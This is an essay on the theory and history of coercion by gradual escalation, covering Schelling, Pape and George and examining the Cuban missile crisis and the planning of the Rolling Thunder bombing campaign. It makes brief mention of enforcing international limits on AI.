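# The critique of gradual escalation in coercion, from the Vietnam air campaigns to limits on AI

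## What coercion by gradual steps means

Gradualism, or graduated escalation, means raising pressure on an opponent in deliberate steps, usually with pauses to see whether the opponent gives way. The threat of further harm is supposed to influence the opponent more than the harm already done. Governments have tried it with bombing, blockades, economic sanctions and arms deliveries to an ally, and some proposals for enforcing international limits on artificial intelligence now follow the same pattern.

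Coercion by gradual steps has a bad reputation among most soldiers because of Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, which grew heavier by stages and failed to make the North give up the war in the South. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, made that lesson part of his doctrine on the use of force. In *Airpower and Gradual Escalation*, a thesis for the US Air Force's school for strategists, Huggins (2000) reported that most officers would not even consider the idea. Huggins thought it was too early to reject it, because NATO had just bombed Yugoslavia by gradual steps and achieved its aims.

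### Coercion, deterrence and compellence

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make someone choose differently. The coercer is the state applying the pressure, and the target is the state whose conduct it hopes to change. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force, in which the attacker takes what it wants without needing the victim to decide anything. Germany coerced Denmark in the Second World War, when the threat of violence made the Danes submit and the country came through almost unharmed. Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was brute force. *The Essence of Coercive Air Power* (Mueller 2007) points out that the Israelis wanted the reactor gone and presumably did not expect to change Baghdad's mind about wanting a bomb.

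Deterrence is coercion that persuades a target not to start something, which was the purpose of the Western garrison in Berlin. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, persuades a target to stop or undo something. In one of his examples, French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, and in June 1945 President Truman got them out by announcing that the French army would receive no more American supplies until they left. The two kinds of coercion overlap. Mueller notes that an effort to halt an invasion already under way could count as either. Schelling thought that stopping conduct in progress is much like compellence, since the coercer usually has to act first.

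A coercer also chooses what to attack. Punishment hurts things the target values, as the American air raid on Libya did in 1986. Denial defeats the means by which the target hopes to succeed. By June 1945, for example, Japan's leaders had written off what they held in China, along with Formosa and Korea, and would have conceded all of it. They would not concede the home islands, because they still hoped to defend them.

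Resolve is how much loss and risk a state will accept over the matter in dispute. It differs from strength. France had the stronger army in Algeria but left in 1962 because it became unwilling to keep fighting before its opponents did.

The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Explaining Military Coercion*, a chapter of *Bombing to Win* (1996), put the target's decision into a short formula:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

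R is the value to the target of holding out. B is the benefit of holding out, and p(B) is the chance of getting it. C is the cost of holding out, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. The target gives in when R falls below zero. Punishment raises C, and denial lowers p(B). Pape's risk strategy raises p(C). The coercer inflicts civilian damage at a slowly rising rate so that the target comes to expect much worse. This is the purest form of gradualism, though a coercer can also attack military targets step by step.

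### Alexander George's four forms

Coercion does not have to be gradual. The political scientist Alexander George worked out the alternatives, most fully with William Simons in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (second edition, 1994). The book uses "coercive diplomacy" for threats that aim to make an opponent stop or reverse something it has already begun. A state may back the threat with a small show of force, and may also offer the opponent something for complying. George distinguished four forms of coercive diplomacy, which Levy's *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (2008) sets out clearly.

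An ultimatum contains a demand, a deadline and a threat, such as "withdraw your troops from the island by Friday or we will destroy your fleet." A tacit ultimatum has the same parts but leaves at least one implied, perhaps by moving bombers forward and remarking that time is short. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes the demand with no explicit threat or deadline, takes one limited step, and waits for the effect before deciding on another. In the gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces from the outset that pressure will rise in stages until the troops leave.

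The turning of the screw is gradualism in the full sense. Try-and-see becomes a weaker form of gradualism when the coercer keeps adding steps, weaker because the coercer has not warned the target that more will follow. Neither kind of ultimatum is gradualism, since both threaten a single large escalation. George and Simons observe that leaders who waver can shift from one form to another unintentionally, so a campaign that looks like a careful turning of the screw may be improvised.

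Governments sometimes retaliate once, lightly, and intend to do nothing more. George and Simons reserve the word "reprisal" for an action meant only to punish an offence. They call force "exemplary" when a government uses just enough to make its threat of greater force believable. Only exemplary force is part of gradualism. The two can look identical from the outside, and historians have trouble telling them apart if the government never makes clear which it intended.

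Attacks may also escalate slowly because a government lacks the means to strike harder. If it has few aircraft within range, for example, its attacks will grow as more arrive. Huggins counts this as gradualism that circumstances force on the commander, but it makes more sense to treat it separately. The government is holding nothing back, so it does not intend its light first attacks to signal restraint, although the target may well interpret them that way.

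### Why Schelling wanted harm in reserve

Schelling uses a scene from a pirate film to illustrate the trouble with large threats. The captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is, but the prisoner says nothing. The mate laughs because the prisoner knows he can't tell them anything if they cut his throat.

Deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a state can attach an enormous bomb to a tripwire, and if the threat works, the bomb never goes off. A state trying to compel another to act often has to start doing harm before the target believes the threat, then continue until the target complies. The harm must therefore be something the coercer can itself tolerate for that long, which is one reason to start with something modest.

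The target must also be able to end the harm by complying. Once the coercer has destroyed everything the target cares about, giving in can't protect any of it. Schelling wrote that brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". The coercer must therefore hold back some harm, and the target must believe that this harm will come if it refuses and won't come if it complies. People tend to forget the second condition. Schelling admits that he relied on vague warnings of his anger at home, and that they lost their effect when one child told another he was already angry.

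Compliance also takes time, because a faction may have to win an argument or a minister may have to lose office before a government gives in. The deadline has to be long enough for the target to comply, but short enough that it must. A campaign that escalates in steps seems to meet all these requirements, because it starts at a bearable level, keeps the worst in reserve and leaves the target time to decide. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, adds that this approach appealed to theorists of limited war because it seemed to promise influence without committing more force than necessary.

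Huggins concludes that Schelling's ideal compellent campaign is a graduated one, but Schelling's text does not go that far. The ideal action in *The Art of Commitment* does little harm if the target complies and great harm if it refuses. It stops automatically when the target complies, and the coercer cannot call it back. A bombing campaign that officials can halt in any week is a kind of action Schelling ranked lower, because a target who knows they can halt it can hope that they will. He anticipated much of the later critique when he compared low-level pressure to a driver who nudges the fenders of the car in his way instead of speeding towards it. The driver runs less risk but also shows less conviction.

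Echevarria's more basic objection is that the theory assumes targets would rather negotiate than suffer too much harm. Schelling himself later said of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, that "they weren't rational". But a rational target may endure almost any harm if it values B highly enough.

### The critique as three claims

The case against gradualism usually arrives as a single complaint. It contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

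According to the signalling argument, small steps lead the target to think that the coercer lacks resolve. In Pape's account, the target tends to attribute the coercer's restraint to political constraints, such as nervous voters, reluctant allies or fear of a third country joining in, rather than to free choice. It then concludes that the attacks will never go far above their present level, so p(C) falls just when the coercer believes it is raising it. The effect is probably not universal. President Kennedy took a very small step in April 1961 when he ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms. George and Simons cite this as the kind of action that can have a disproportionate effect when a credible threat stands behind it.

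The adaptation argument is that the time between steps lets the target defend itself, disperse what it values, find substitutes and look for allies. Modern economies are good at adapting. Over three wars, from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, Britain's ability to make up for food shortages grew faster than its dependence on imported food. Pape is especially critical of pauses, and says that theorists who recommend well-timed pauses for signalling have things "exactly backward". When armistice talks opened in Korea in 1951, the United States largely stopped its ground offensives, and the talks dragged on for two more years.

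The better-alternative argument is that a heavier and faster opening was available and would have worked at acceptable risk. This doesn't follow from the first two claims, though critics often treat it as if it did. In an invented example, the disputed territory is worth 100 to the target, which has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it by holding out, so the expected benefit of resisting is 90. A gradual coercer threatens damage worth 60. The target disperses its factories, which reduces the possible damage to 40, and having watched the coercer's restraint, it sees only an even chance of suffering that. The expected damage is therefore 20, so signalling and adaptation have together reduced the pressure by two-thirds. But if the coercer instead inflicted the full 60 at once, with certainty, resisting would still be worth 30 to the target, and it would still hold out.

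Pape thinks risk strategies fail because they are diluted punishment, but he also thinks undiluted punishment rarely works. The bombing of Japan, the most devastating campaign of its kind, killed 900,000 people out of 70 million, and he judges that burning Japanese cities made little difference to the outcome. He writes that in more than thirty major strategic air campaigns, air power never drove the masses into the streets to demand anything. Someone who accepts these findings can agree that gradual bombing looks weak and gives the target time, and still deny that heavier bombing of the same kind would have worked better.

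A critic of gradual escalation can still argue for heavy denial instead of heavy punishment. Pape believes that denial is the most effective strategy and works best at full intensity. But its success depends on how the target fights. An army of tanks and artillery needs a constant flow of fuel and ammunition, which bombers can cut, while guerrillas need very little. An attack that would make the target agree to terms may also bring its ally into the war, in which case the option existed but carried an unacceptable risk.

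### Firmness and spirals

Defenders of small steps worry more that the target will retaliate than that it will hold out. They fear a spiral, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive moves for aggression and responds with more force. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and is watching for weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness keeps the peace. The standard example is Hitler in the 1930s, who, as Levy describes, kept each demand limited so that Britain and France would have little motive to resist it. In the spiral model, the opponent is mainly afraid. It mistakes firmness for preparation to attack, so it arms itself. The first state knows its own intentions are peaceful, so it can explain the arming only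 as hostility and becomes firmer still. The standard example is Europe before 1914.

The same heavy opening might therefore stop one opponent and provoke another. The result depends on what the opponent wants, which the coercer usually has to guess. Levy gives a reason to expect trouble even between cautious governments. People take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a state that has lost territory still regards it as its own for some time. Each side in a dispute can then believe it is the defender.

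Small steps reduce the risk from misjudging an opponent. A coercer that starts low can watch the reaction, and Schelling thought it could lower the danger further by tying its pressure closely to its demand, so that the target can see what is not at issue. The drawback is that an expansionist opponent will take a low start for weakness. A gradual campaign can also avoid a spiral without moving the target. It can still have been the right choice if a heavier campaign would have brought in a great power.

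### Creeping breaches

The target can use small steps too. In a creeping breach, also called salami tactics, it violates a limit in steps that each seem too small to be worth a strong response. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The tactic works because most limits are vague at the edges and nobody wants to start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border. If anyone objects to the first trespass, the violator can call it an accident, and otherwise can treat it as a precedent. The tactic can fail because the other side may decide at some unpredictable point that it has had enough, and Schelling thought a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable might help to discourage it. If a state edged past an agreed limit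 on AI, the others would have to choose between answering in small steps of their own and responding severely to a small offence.

Whether a case of gradual pressure supports the critics or the defenders turns on four questions:

1. Did the small steps signal weakness to the target?
2. Did the target use the time between them to adapt?
3. Would a heavier opening have done better, at a risk the coercer could accept?
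4. Did restraint prevent a wider conflict?

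## Cuba, 1962: pressure applied in careful steps

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate them. By 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove them, and the United States had neither bombed nor invaded the island. The crisis is the strongest example for defenders of gradual pressure, although Kennedy did not rely on small steps alone.

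### The options before Kennedy

Kennedy spent the first week secretly debating with advisers in the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExCom. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first suggested living with the missiles but soon changed his mind. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, wanted an air strike on the missiles alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb other targets too, and the ExCom expected that an air strike would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The alternative was a naval blockade, which Kennedy called a "quarantine" because a blockade could count as an act of war.

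The blockade could keep more missiles out of Cuba, but it could not remove those already there, which Soviet crews would go on preparing for launch. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, recalled that the blockade "appeared almost irrelevant to the problem of missiles". Alexander George, who wrote the chapter on Cuba in the 1971 edition of George and Simons, concluded that even its supporters had only a vague idea of how it would get the missiles out.

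Kennedy chose the quarantine anyway, because he could start the confrontation without firing on anyone and still order an air strike later. George adds a psychological reason. Since the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Kennedy had worried that Khrushchev thought him weak. He had said of Khrushchev that "he has to see you move", and the quarantine let him do that without starting a war.

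Some advisers had favoured the air strike only because they hoped a warning would be enough. Sorensen tried to draft the warning as a letter to Khrushchev but gave up, because every version amounted to an ultimatum that no great power could accept. The ExCom never settled what should follow if the quarantine failed. Some members wanted to go straight to an air strike, while McNamara preferred to take several more steps first.

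### What the advocates of a strike did not know

On 24 October the Defense Department announced that 5,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, according to the Chief of Naval Operations' report in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. The Nuclear Museum puts the real number at 41,902 soldiers. Most wore civilian clothes, and their hosts introduced them as agricultural specialists.

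Russian officials revealed after the Cold War that the Soviet force also had 162 nuclear weapons. The first warheads arrived on 4 October, before the ExCom had met, and the last left on 1 December. American intelligence never detected the warheads in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022).

Many of these were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield. According to the National Security Archive, an independent research institute, the Soviet plans began with 80 cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added 12 warheads for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft, bringing the total to 98 tactical nuclear weapons. George wrote in 1971 that American intelligence had found Soviet ground units with tactical nuclear weapons by the end of the crisis. More likely, it had found the Luna launchers,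 which could fire conventional or nuclear rockets, but didn't know the warheads were there.

Whether Soviet troops would have used their nuclear weapons is less certain. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (second edition) states that Khrushchev gave his commanders advance permission to fire them at an invasion force, but historians have since disputed that this permission was in effect during the crisis. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, the Soviet commander of nuclear forces in Cuba later warned that "only madmen could unleash a war" with such weapons. Still, an invasion would have sent American marines against an army eight times the announced size and armed with nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington had planned for.

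### The quarantine day by day

Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of Monday 22 October. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, but set no deadline. He called the quarantine an initial step and told Americans to expect "many months of sacrifice and self-discipline". An hour earlier his commanders had raised the alert level of most American forces around the world.

On Tuesday Kennedy waited for the Organization of American States to approve the plan, which it did by 19 votes to none. He then signed a proclamation taking effect at ten the next morning. That night his brother Robert, the Attorney General, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and reported that Soviet ships still seemed to have orders to sail through. The British ambassador suggested giving Moscow more time, and Kennedy moved the line from 800 miles off Cuba to 500. The Navy had wanted the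 greater distance to protect its ships from fighters based in Cuba, but the new line was still out of range of the Soviet bombers there.

The ships turned back on Wednesday. George thought in 1971 that the Navy's harassment of Soviet submarines had probably persuaded Khrushchev to recall the ships, but the timing is evidence against this. The Navy picked up the first radio bearings of ships reversing course at about nine, an hour before the quarantine began. According to a chronology from the National Security Archive, McNamara did not tell Kennedy until ten that a submarine was close to two of the ships the Navy meant to stop. Announcing the quarantine and allowing a day and a half for new orders to go out seem to have been enough to turn the ships back.

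Kennedy kept looking for ways to avoid a clash. When the *Kimovsk*, a freighter suspected of carrying military equipment, appeared to have turned around, he told the Navy not to intercept it. That afternoon Under Secretary of State George Ball argued against stopping any of the ships still heading for Cuba, since those with weapons had apparently gone back. Admiral Ricketts, the Navy's second-in-command, replied that it would look bad to declare a blockade and then stop no ships.

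Early on Thursday an American destroyer drew alongside the Soviet tanker *Bucharest*. The two crews wished each other good morning, the Soviet crew reported that they carried only petroleum, and the Navy let the tanker go. The Navy also shadowed an East German cruise ship until late that night, then let it pass.

The Navy first boarded a ship on Friday morning. Kennedy had chosen the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, to show he would enforce the quarantine without humiliating a Soviet crew. The boarding party checked the ship's papers, opened one hold and left after half an hour. Its cargo was sulphur, newsprint, lathes and 12 trucks.

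### The ultimatum and the missiles in Turkey

By then the quarantine had done all a blockade could do, but work on the missile sites was going faster than ever. On Saturday 27 October, the Navy reported that six medium-range sites were operational.

Khrushchev had begun to bargain on Friday, offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning he also asked the Americans to withdraw their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. George suggests that he increased his demands because Washington had shown interest in the first offer so quickly. Then a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and gunners fired on other American planes flying low over the island.

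Until then Kennedy had kept to what George calls try-and-see. That evening he sent his brother Robert to tell Dobrynin that he needed a commitment by the next day, and that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them". Robert Kennedy insisted that this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum, though it contained a demand, a deadline and a threat. He also gave a private assurance that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, provided that nobody treated this as part of the bargain. A few hours earlier the Pentagon had announced that the Jupiters could not be withdrawn. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday.

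On George's reading, the slow approach persuaded Khrushchev that Kennedy was serious and stopped further deliveries, but getting the missiles out also required a deadline and a concession. The Jupiter missiles Kennedy offered to withdraw were few and obsolete, and he had already decided to remove them. George still considers the offer a real concession, because trading away an ally's missiles under pressure could have damaged the American position in NATO.

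The ultimatum's effect is easy to overstate. That December, Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet that on the morning of October 27 he had received warnings of an American attack within two or three days. If so, he was alarmed well before Robert Kennedy spoke to Dobrynin. The threat may also have been partly a bluff. McNamara later said he would next have recommended adding petroleum to the banned cargoes, and George doubts that President Kennedy would have gone straight to an air strike.

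George distinguishes the size of each step from whether the coercer sets a deadline, a difference that both sides of the argument over gradualism tend to miss. A government can escalate in large steps without setting a deadline, or take small steps and then set one, as Kennedy did.

### George's conditions for success

George compared Cuba with two other American attempts at coercion, in Laos in 1961 and Vietnam in 1965, and listed eight conditions that favour success. All eight were present in Laos and Cuba, but perhaps six were missing or weak in Vietnam. George and Simons revised the list for the 1994 edition and ranked four conditions above the rest. The target must believe that the coercer cares more about the dispute than the target does, that it has to answer soon, and that refusal will bring an escalation it cannot accept. The terms of the settlement must also be clear.

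The coercer can influence the first of these by limiting its demands. Kennedy asked only for the removal of the missiles. Demanding that Khrushchev also abandon Fidel Castro's government would have given the Soviet Union much more to fight for. The demand was urgent because Kennedy wanted the missiles gone before they were ready to fire. Both leaders could see that the next stage might be nuclear war.

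President Johnson had little of this when he began bombing North Vietnam. He wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South just as its leaders thought they were close to unifying the country. He set no deadline, and the war in the South would have gone on even if Hanoi had complied. Its leaders also believed they could win a larger ground war against the Americans. George therefore rejected the view that Johnson should simply have made a stronger threat. An ultimatum would probably have forced him to choose between backing down and fighting a war he was trying to avoid.

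The conditions are more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one. They come from a handful of cases, and three of the four most important are the target's beliefs, which the coercer has to guess. Urgency can also backfire. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in July 1941, Japan's leaders felt acute time pressure and decided to attack.

### False beliefs and accidents

Cuba also supports a more general argument for going slowly. At the start of a crisis, each government believes some things that are false and does not know which they are. Small steps give both time to find out before either does something it cannot undo. On Tuesday night Kennedy feared that Soviet ships would run the blockade, and by Wednesday afternoon he knew that many had turned back. On Saturday some members of the ExCom took the loss of the U-2 as a sign that Moscow had decided on a showdown. George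 thought local commanders might have fired without permission, and most historians now believe that they did. Kennedy refused to retaliate at once, so that mistake did not lead to American bombing.

But waiting did not correct every mistake. The Americans still did not know about the warheads at the end of the week, and if Khrushchev had refused, they might have invaded the following week, still unaware of them. The settlement did not cover the tactical weapons. According to the Carnegie Corporation, the Soviet government meant to leave them in Cuba secretly, but on 22 November Deputy Prime Minister Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans that the weapons had to go.

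The slow pace did not prevent dangerous accidents. On the same Saturday, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East. According to the Navy Department Library, the Joint Chiefs had plans to attack anti-aircraft sites within two hours of losing a reconnaissance plane, and to bomb Cuba on a large scale within 12 hours if the fighting grew. At sea, the Navy followed Soviet submarines until they had to surface, and was prepared to signal to them with practice depth charges. The destroyer *Cecil* pursued one submarine for 35 hours, the Navy Department Library records. American intelligence had missed the submarines' nuclear torpedoes, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022).

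These incidents count against a slow campaign in one respect, because each further day brought more flights over Cuba and more encounters with submarines, any of which could have started the spiral that small steps are supposed to prevent. Kennedy came to think so too, and George believes that Kennedy's fear of losing control drove him to set a deadline. But it is hard to see how the incidents support a heavy opening. Kennedy had slowed the boarding of ships, while the reconnaissance and the hunt for submarines went on at full speed. An air strike would have deliberately killed Soviet soldiers on the first day.

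### The four questions

Small steps did not give Khrushchev a lasting impression of weakness. He tested Kennedy by speeding up work on the missile sites and increasing his demands, but he never sent a ship carrying weapons across the quarantine line. It probably helped that the United States was openly assembling an invasion force while it let tankers through.

The target adapted. Soviet crews used the week to ready and camouflage missiles, and their anti-aircraft missiles came into service at about the same time. By the end, McNamara thought an air strike was riskier than sinking a Soviet ship.

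Kennedy could have opened with an air strike, but not with an invasion. On 23 October McNamara told him that the invasion forces needed another seven days. Acheson continued to think an air strike was the better choice and said that Kennedy had been "phenomenally lucky" to succeed without one. A strike might well have destroyed most of the missiles, but the risk was unacceptable because an invasion would likely have followed, and it would have met troops and nuclear weapons that its planners knew nothing about.

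Restraint probably prevented a wider conflict. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to respond to even a forcible search of a Soviet ship by moving against West Berlin, and Khrushchev would have found it much harder to ignore an attack that killed Soviet troops.

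## Planning Rolling Thunder, 1964–65: why the slow option was chosen

President Johnson kept most of the advisers who had advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1964 they were looking for a way to save South Vietnam. Its government was losing the countryside to the Viet Cong, whom communist North Vietnam supplied and directed. The government also fell repeatedly; Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, counts seven governments in Saigon in 1964 alone.

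*Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011) and *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* (2011) cover the planning almost day by day. Both are volumes of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, and are dated here by their declassification. The officials they describe had much less faith in gradual bombing than its critics tend to assume.

### The three options

On 1 November 1964, two days before the presidential election, the Viet Cong mortared the American air base at Bien Hoa. They killed at least four Americans and wrecked several of the bombers that Washington had stationed there as a warning to Hanoi. Johnson decided not to retaliate, partly because his advisers feared a North Vietnamese or Chinese response. He set up a working group under William Bundy, an Assistant Secretary of State, to study what to do next.

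Bundy drafted the group's options paper with John McNaughton, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964) shows how Bundy explained the choices to Johnson on 19 November:

- Option A: continue as before, but add reprisals for any further attack like Bien Hoa.
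- Option B: apply a "hard/fast squeeze", a systematic series of attacks on the North of increasing intensity, with negotiations not an immediate goal.
- Option C: apply a slow, controlled squeeze in order to bring about negotiations.

Option B also called for escalating in steps, but faster than C. Under B, the United States would keep bombing during negotiations until the North met American demands, whereas under C it would stop once talks began and threaten to resume.

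The group preferred C, although its own paper gave B the better chance of success. It thought B might, at best, bring Hanoi to a real settlement, whereas C might lead the North to feign compliance and try again later. But C left officials free to escalate, slow down or stop whenever they liked. B looked almost irreversible, and the group could imagine it ending with American troops landing in North Vietnam.

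*Military Pressures Against NVN* describes how the options grew more alike during November. Option A came to include some light attacks on the North, and Option C came to include tougher negotiating terms, so Johnson was left to choose between degrees of bombing. On 19 November McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser and William's brother, pointed out that nobody had made progress on a "devil's advocate" case for negotiation and withdrawal. Others replied that George Ball had started on it but was busy with other assignments.

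On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of about thirty days, which added little to what the Americans were already doing. He agreed only in principle to a second phase along the lines of Option C. That phase would last two to six months, begin in the southern part of North Vietnam and move northward, and could end with mined harbours and a naval blockade.

The first phase was a poor signal. McNamara limited the new American missions over Laos to two a week, with four aircraft each. The North Vietnamese apparently could not tell them apart from the Laotian air force's raids until well into January.

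### The Joint Chiefs' 94 targets

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to hit much harder. That spring, military planners had listed 94 targets in North Vietnam. They picked targets whose loss would reduce the North's support for the insurgents, limit its ability to attack its neighbours, or damage it as an industrial state, and estimated what different weights of attack would achieve against each.

After the attack on Bien Hoa, the Joint Chiefs proposed to begin with a day or so of strikes in Laos while American security forces moved into South Vietnam. Over the next three days, B-52s would bomb Phuc Yen, the main airfield near Hanoi, and other aircraft would attack the remaining airfields and the fuel stores around Hanoi and Haiphong. The infiltration routes would come next, then the rest of the target list.

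The Chiefs denied that Option B was their plan, calling it "not a valid formulation of any authoritative views" they knew of. They offered five alternatives and thought two might succeed. One was a graduated programme with a decision in advance to carry it to the limit if necessary, and the other was intense from the start. Either could stop early if Hanoi gave way. The Pentagon historians suspect the working group may have made Option B harsh partly to put senior officials off it. If so, Johnson never considered a heavy opening in the form its supporters wanted.

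The Chiefs went along with gradualism, so it is too simple to say that civilians forced it on them. Their main complaint about Option C was that nobody had decided to see it through. When McNamara asked them in February for an eight-week programme within his limits, they listed the targets in order of rising risk, and only the Air Force chief, General McConnell, thought the result inadequate. Kort reports that the historian H. R. McMaster concluded that the Chiefs hoped graduated pressure would turn into something heavier, and gave it "tacit approval" by working within it.

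### The CIA's questions

The working group's intelligence panel doubted that bombing would break Hanoi's will. The Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, and the panel expected the North's leaders to accept some damage in a test of wills. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, objected that the assessment was too negative, and the group softened the wording.

Harold Ford, the CIA's member of the Working Group, set out his doubts on 21 November in *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964). He agreed that South Vietnam would probably collapse without new American measures and that Option C might make the North reduce its support for the Viet Cong. But he thought it likely that the campaign would stall with an ambiguous result, and he questioned whether the United States would then keep increasing the punishment "in search of elusive victory".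 Saigon might also fall during the bombing. Even if the bombing worked, South Vietnam would need massive help for many years, and Ford asked whether officials risked thinking that B or C could bring success "on the cheap". He wanted a closer look at a stronger version of Option A.

Ford's questions apply almost as much to Option B as to Option C. A faster campaign might have reached the ambiguous result sooner, but it would not have won the war in the South.

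American intelligence agencies never became confident about the bombing. In February 1965 most of them thought Hanoi was somewhat more likely to seek a respite from sustained attacks than to intensify the war, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. By June the majority had reversed its judgement.

### Why officials wanted to go slowly

Officials feared another war like Korea, which China had entered in 1950 as American-led forces approached its border. An early working-group draft warned that defeating North Vietnam, and probably China with it, would almost inevitably lead to ground fighting on the scale of Korea and perhaps the use of nuclear weapons. Mustin answered that the United States didn't need to defeat North Vietnam, only to make it stop supporting the insurgents.

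The group itself considered Chinese intervention very unlikely. After the first raids in February, Chinese propaganda suggested that only an invasion of the North would bring China in. This is some evidence that officials overestimated the danger of heavier bombing, but it's weak because China was responding to very light raids.

They were also wary of the Soviet Union, although in November the working group had expected Moscow to play a minor part. In early February Washington cancelled a naval patrol off the North Vietnamese coast because the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was about to visit Hanoi and might urge moderation there. According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, the visit deepened the Soviet commitment and brought more military aid. In April the Joint Chiefs asked to destroy the first anti-aircraft missile site near Hanoi before it was ready to fire, but they got no decision.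 In June McNamara turned down a similar request because such an attack might directly challenge the Soviet Union. As a result, American pilots would later have to fly against the missiles.

At first, the Saigon government's weakness was a reason to wait. Officials thought it might not survive if the North hit back, so Johnson made the second phase depend on reform and sent Maxwell Taylor, his ambassador, to offer the bombing as an incentive. The generals in Saigon responded by purging the civilian government in December and overthrowing it in January. By then Taylor and William Bundy had come to favour bombing the North anyway, and Taylor had suggested it might serve as an "emergency stimulant" to a failing ally.

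Domestic politics also favoured small steps. Johnson had campaigned on not widening the war, and after his victory he cared most about the Great Society, his programme of social reform. The working group noted that Option B would be hard to justify under the resolution Congress had passed in August, after clashes with North Vietnamese boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. It might even raise the question of who had the power to declare war. A slow campaign could avoid that debate. But the administration also wanted Hanoi to take the change of policy very seriously, which was hard to achieve if Americans were barely to notice it.

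The last reason came closest to Schelling's idea of holding harm in reserve. The working group regarded Hanoi's will as the real target, so unbombed factories and other assets were useful as hostages. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, complained in November that colleagues were thinking too much about damage and too little about the signal. He thought the United States could succeed if it showed the same determination as it had over Berlin and Cuba.

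But North Vietnam had little industry to threaten. In its own assessment, the group described the country's economy as overwhelmingly agricultural and largely decentralised, and doubted that losing its industry would create problems its leaders couldn't control. Washington gained only modest leverage by sparing the factories, though it might not have achieved much more by destroying them.

The Pentagon historians add a plainer explanation, that officials had run out of other ideas. Aid and advice had not worked, and bombing would at least make it look as if the United States had tried.

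### McGeorge Bundy's memorandum

McGeorge Bundy was in South Vietnam on 7 February 1965 when the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku. In *The Situation in Vietnam*, his memorandum to Johnson on his return, he wrote that defeat looked inevitable within a year or so unless the United States did something new. He recommended "sustained reprisal", in which the United States would bomb the North in response to Viet Cong violence in general. The bombing would start at a low level, rise gradually, and fall if the violence fell.

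Bundy told Johnson that the struggle would be long "at its very best" and that there was "no short cut to success". An annex, which *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* reproduces in full, predicts significant aircraft losses, probably a costly fight against the North's whole air defence system, and American casualties that would be higher than before and more visible to the public. Bundy couldn't estimate the odds of success accurately and said only that they might be "somewhere between 25% and 75%".

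He thought the policy would be worth it even if it failed, because nobody could say that the United States had not done all it could. He thought it would also help deter future guerrilla wars, though he admitted that a defeat in Vietnam would greatly weaken this effect.

Bundy wanted the bombing mainly to influence people in the South. He expected it to encourage the government's supporters and discourage the Viet Cong first, and he called pressure on the North's leaders an "important but longer-range purpose". Taylor, another of the campaign's strongest advocates, supported the proposal but reversed the priorities, because he wanted above all to make the North stop intervening.

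### From reprisals to a campaign

Within fourteen hours of the first report from Pleiku, 49 Navy jets had bombed a barracks at Dong Hoi, just north of the border. Three days later the Viet Cong killed 23 Americans in their quarters at Qui Nhon, and the Americans and South Vietnamese answered with a larger raid. This time the White House described the raid as a response to "continued acts of aggression" rather than a reprisal, a description that could justify bombing at any time.

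On 13 February Johnson decided on a programme of "measured and limited air action", soon known as Rolling Thunder. The first strike was due on the 20th, but a coup attempt in Saigon, then a British and Soviet diplomatic initiative, and then bad weather delayed it. The strike that took place on 2 March was officially Rolling Thunder 5, because the first four were never flown. More than a hundred American aircraft hit an ammunition depot while South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a naval base.

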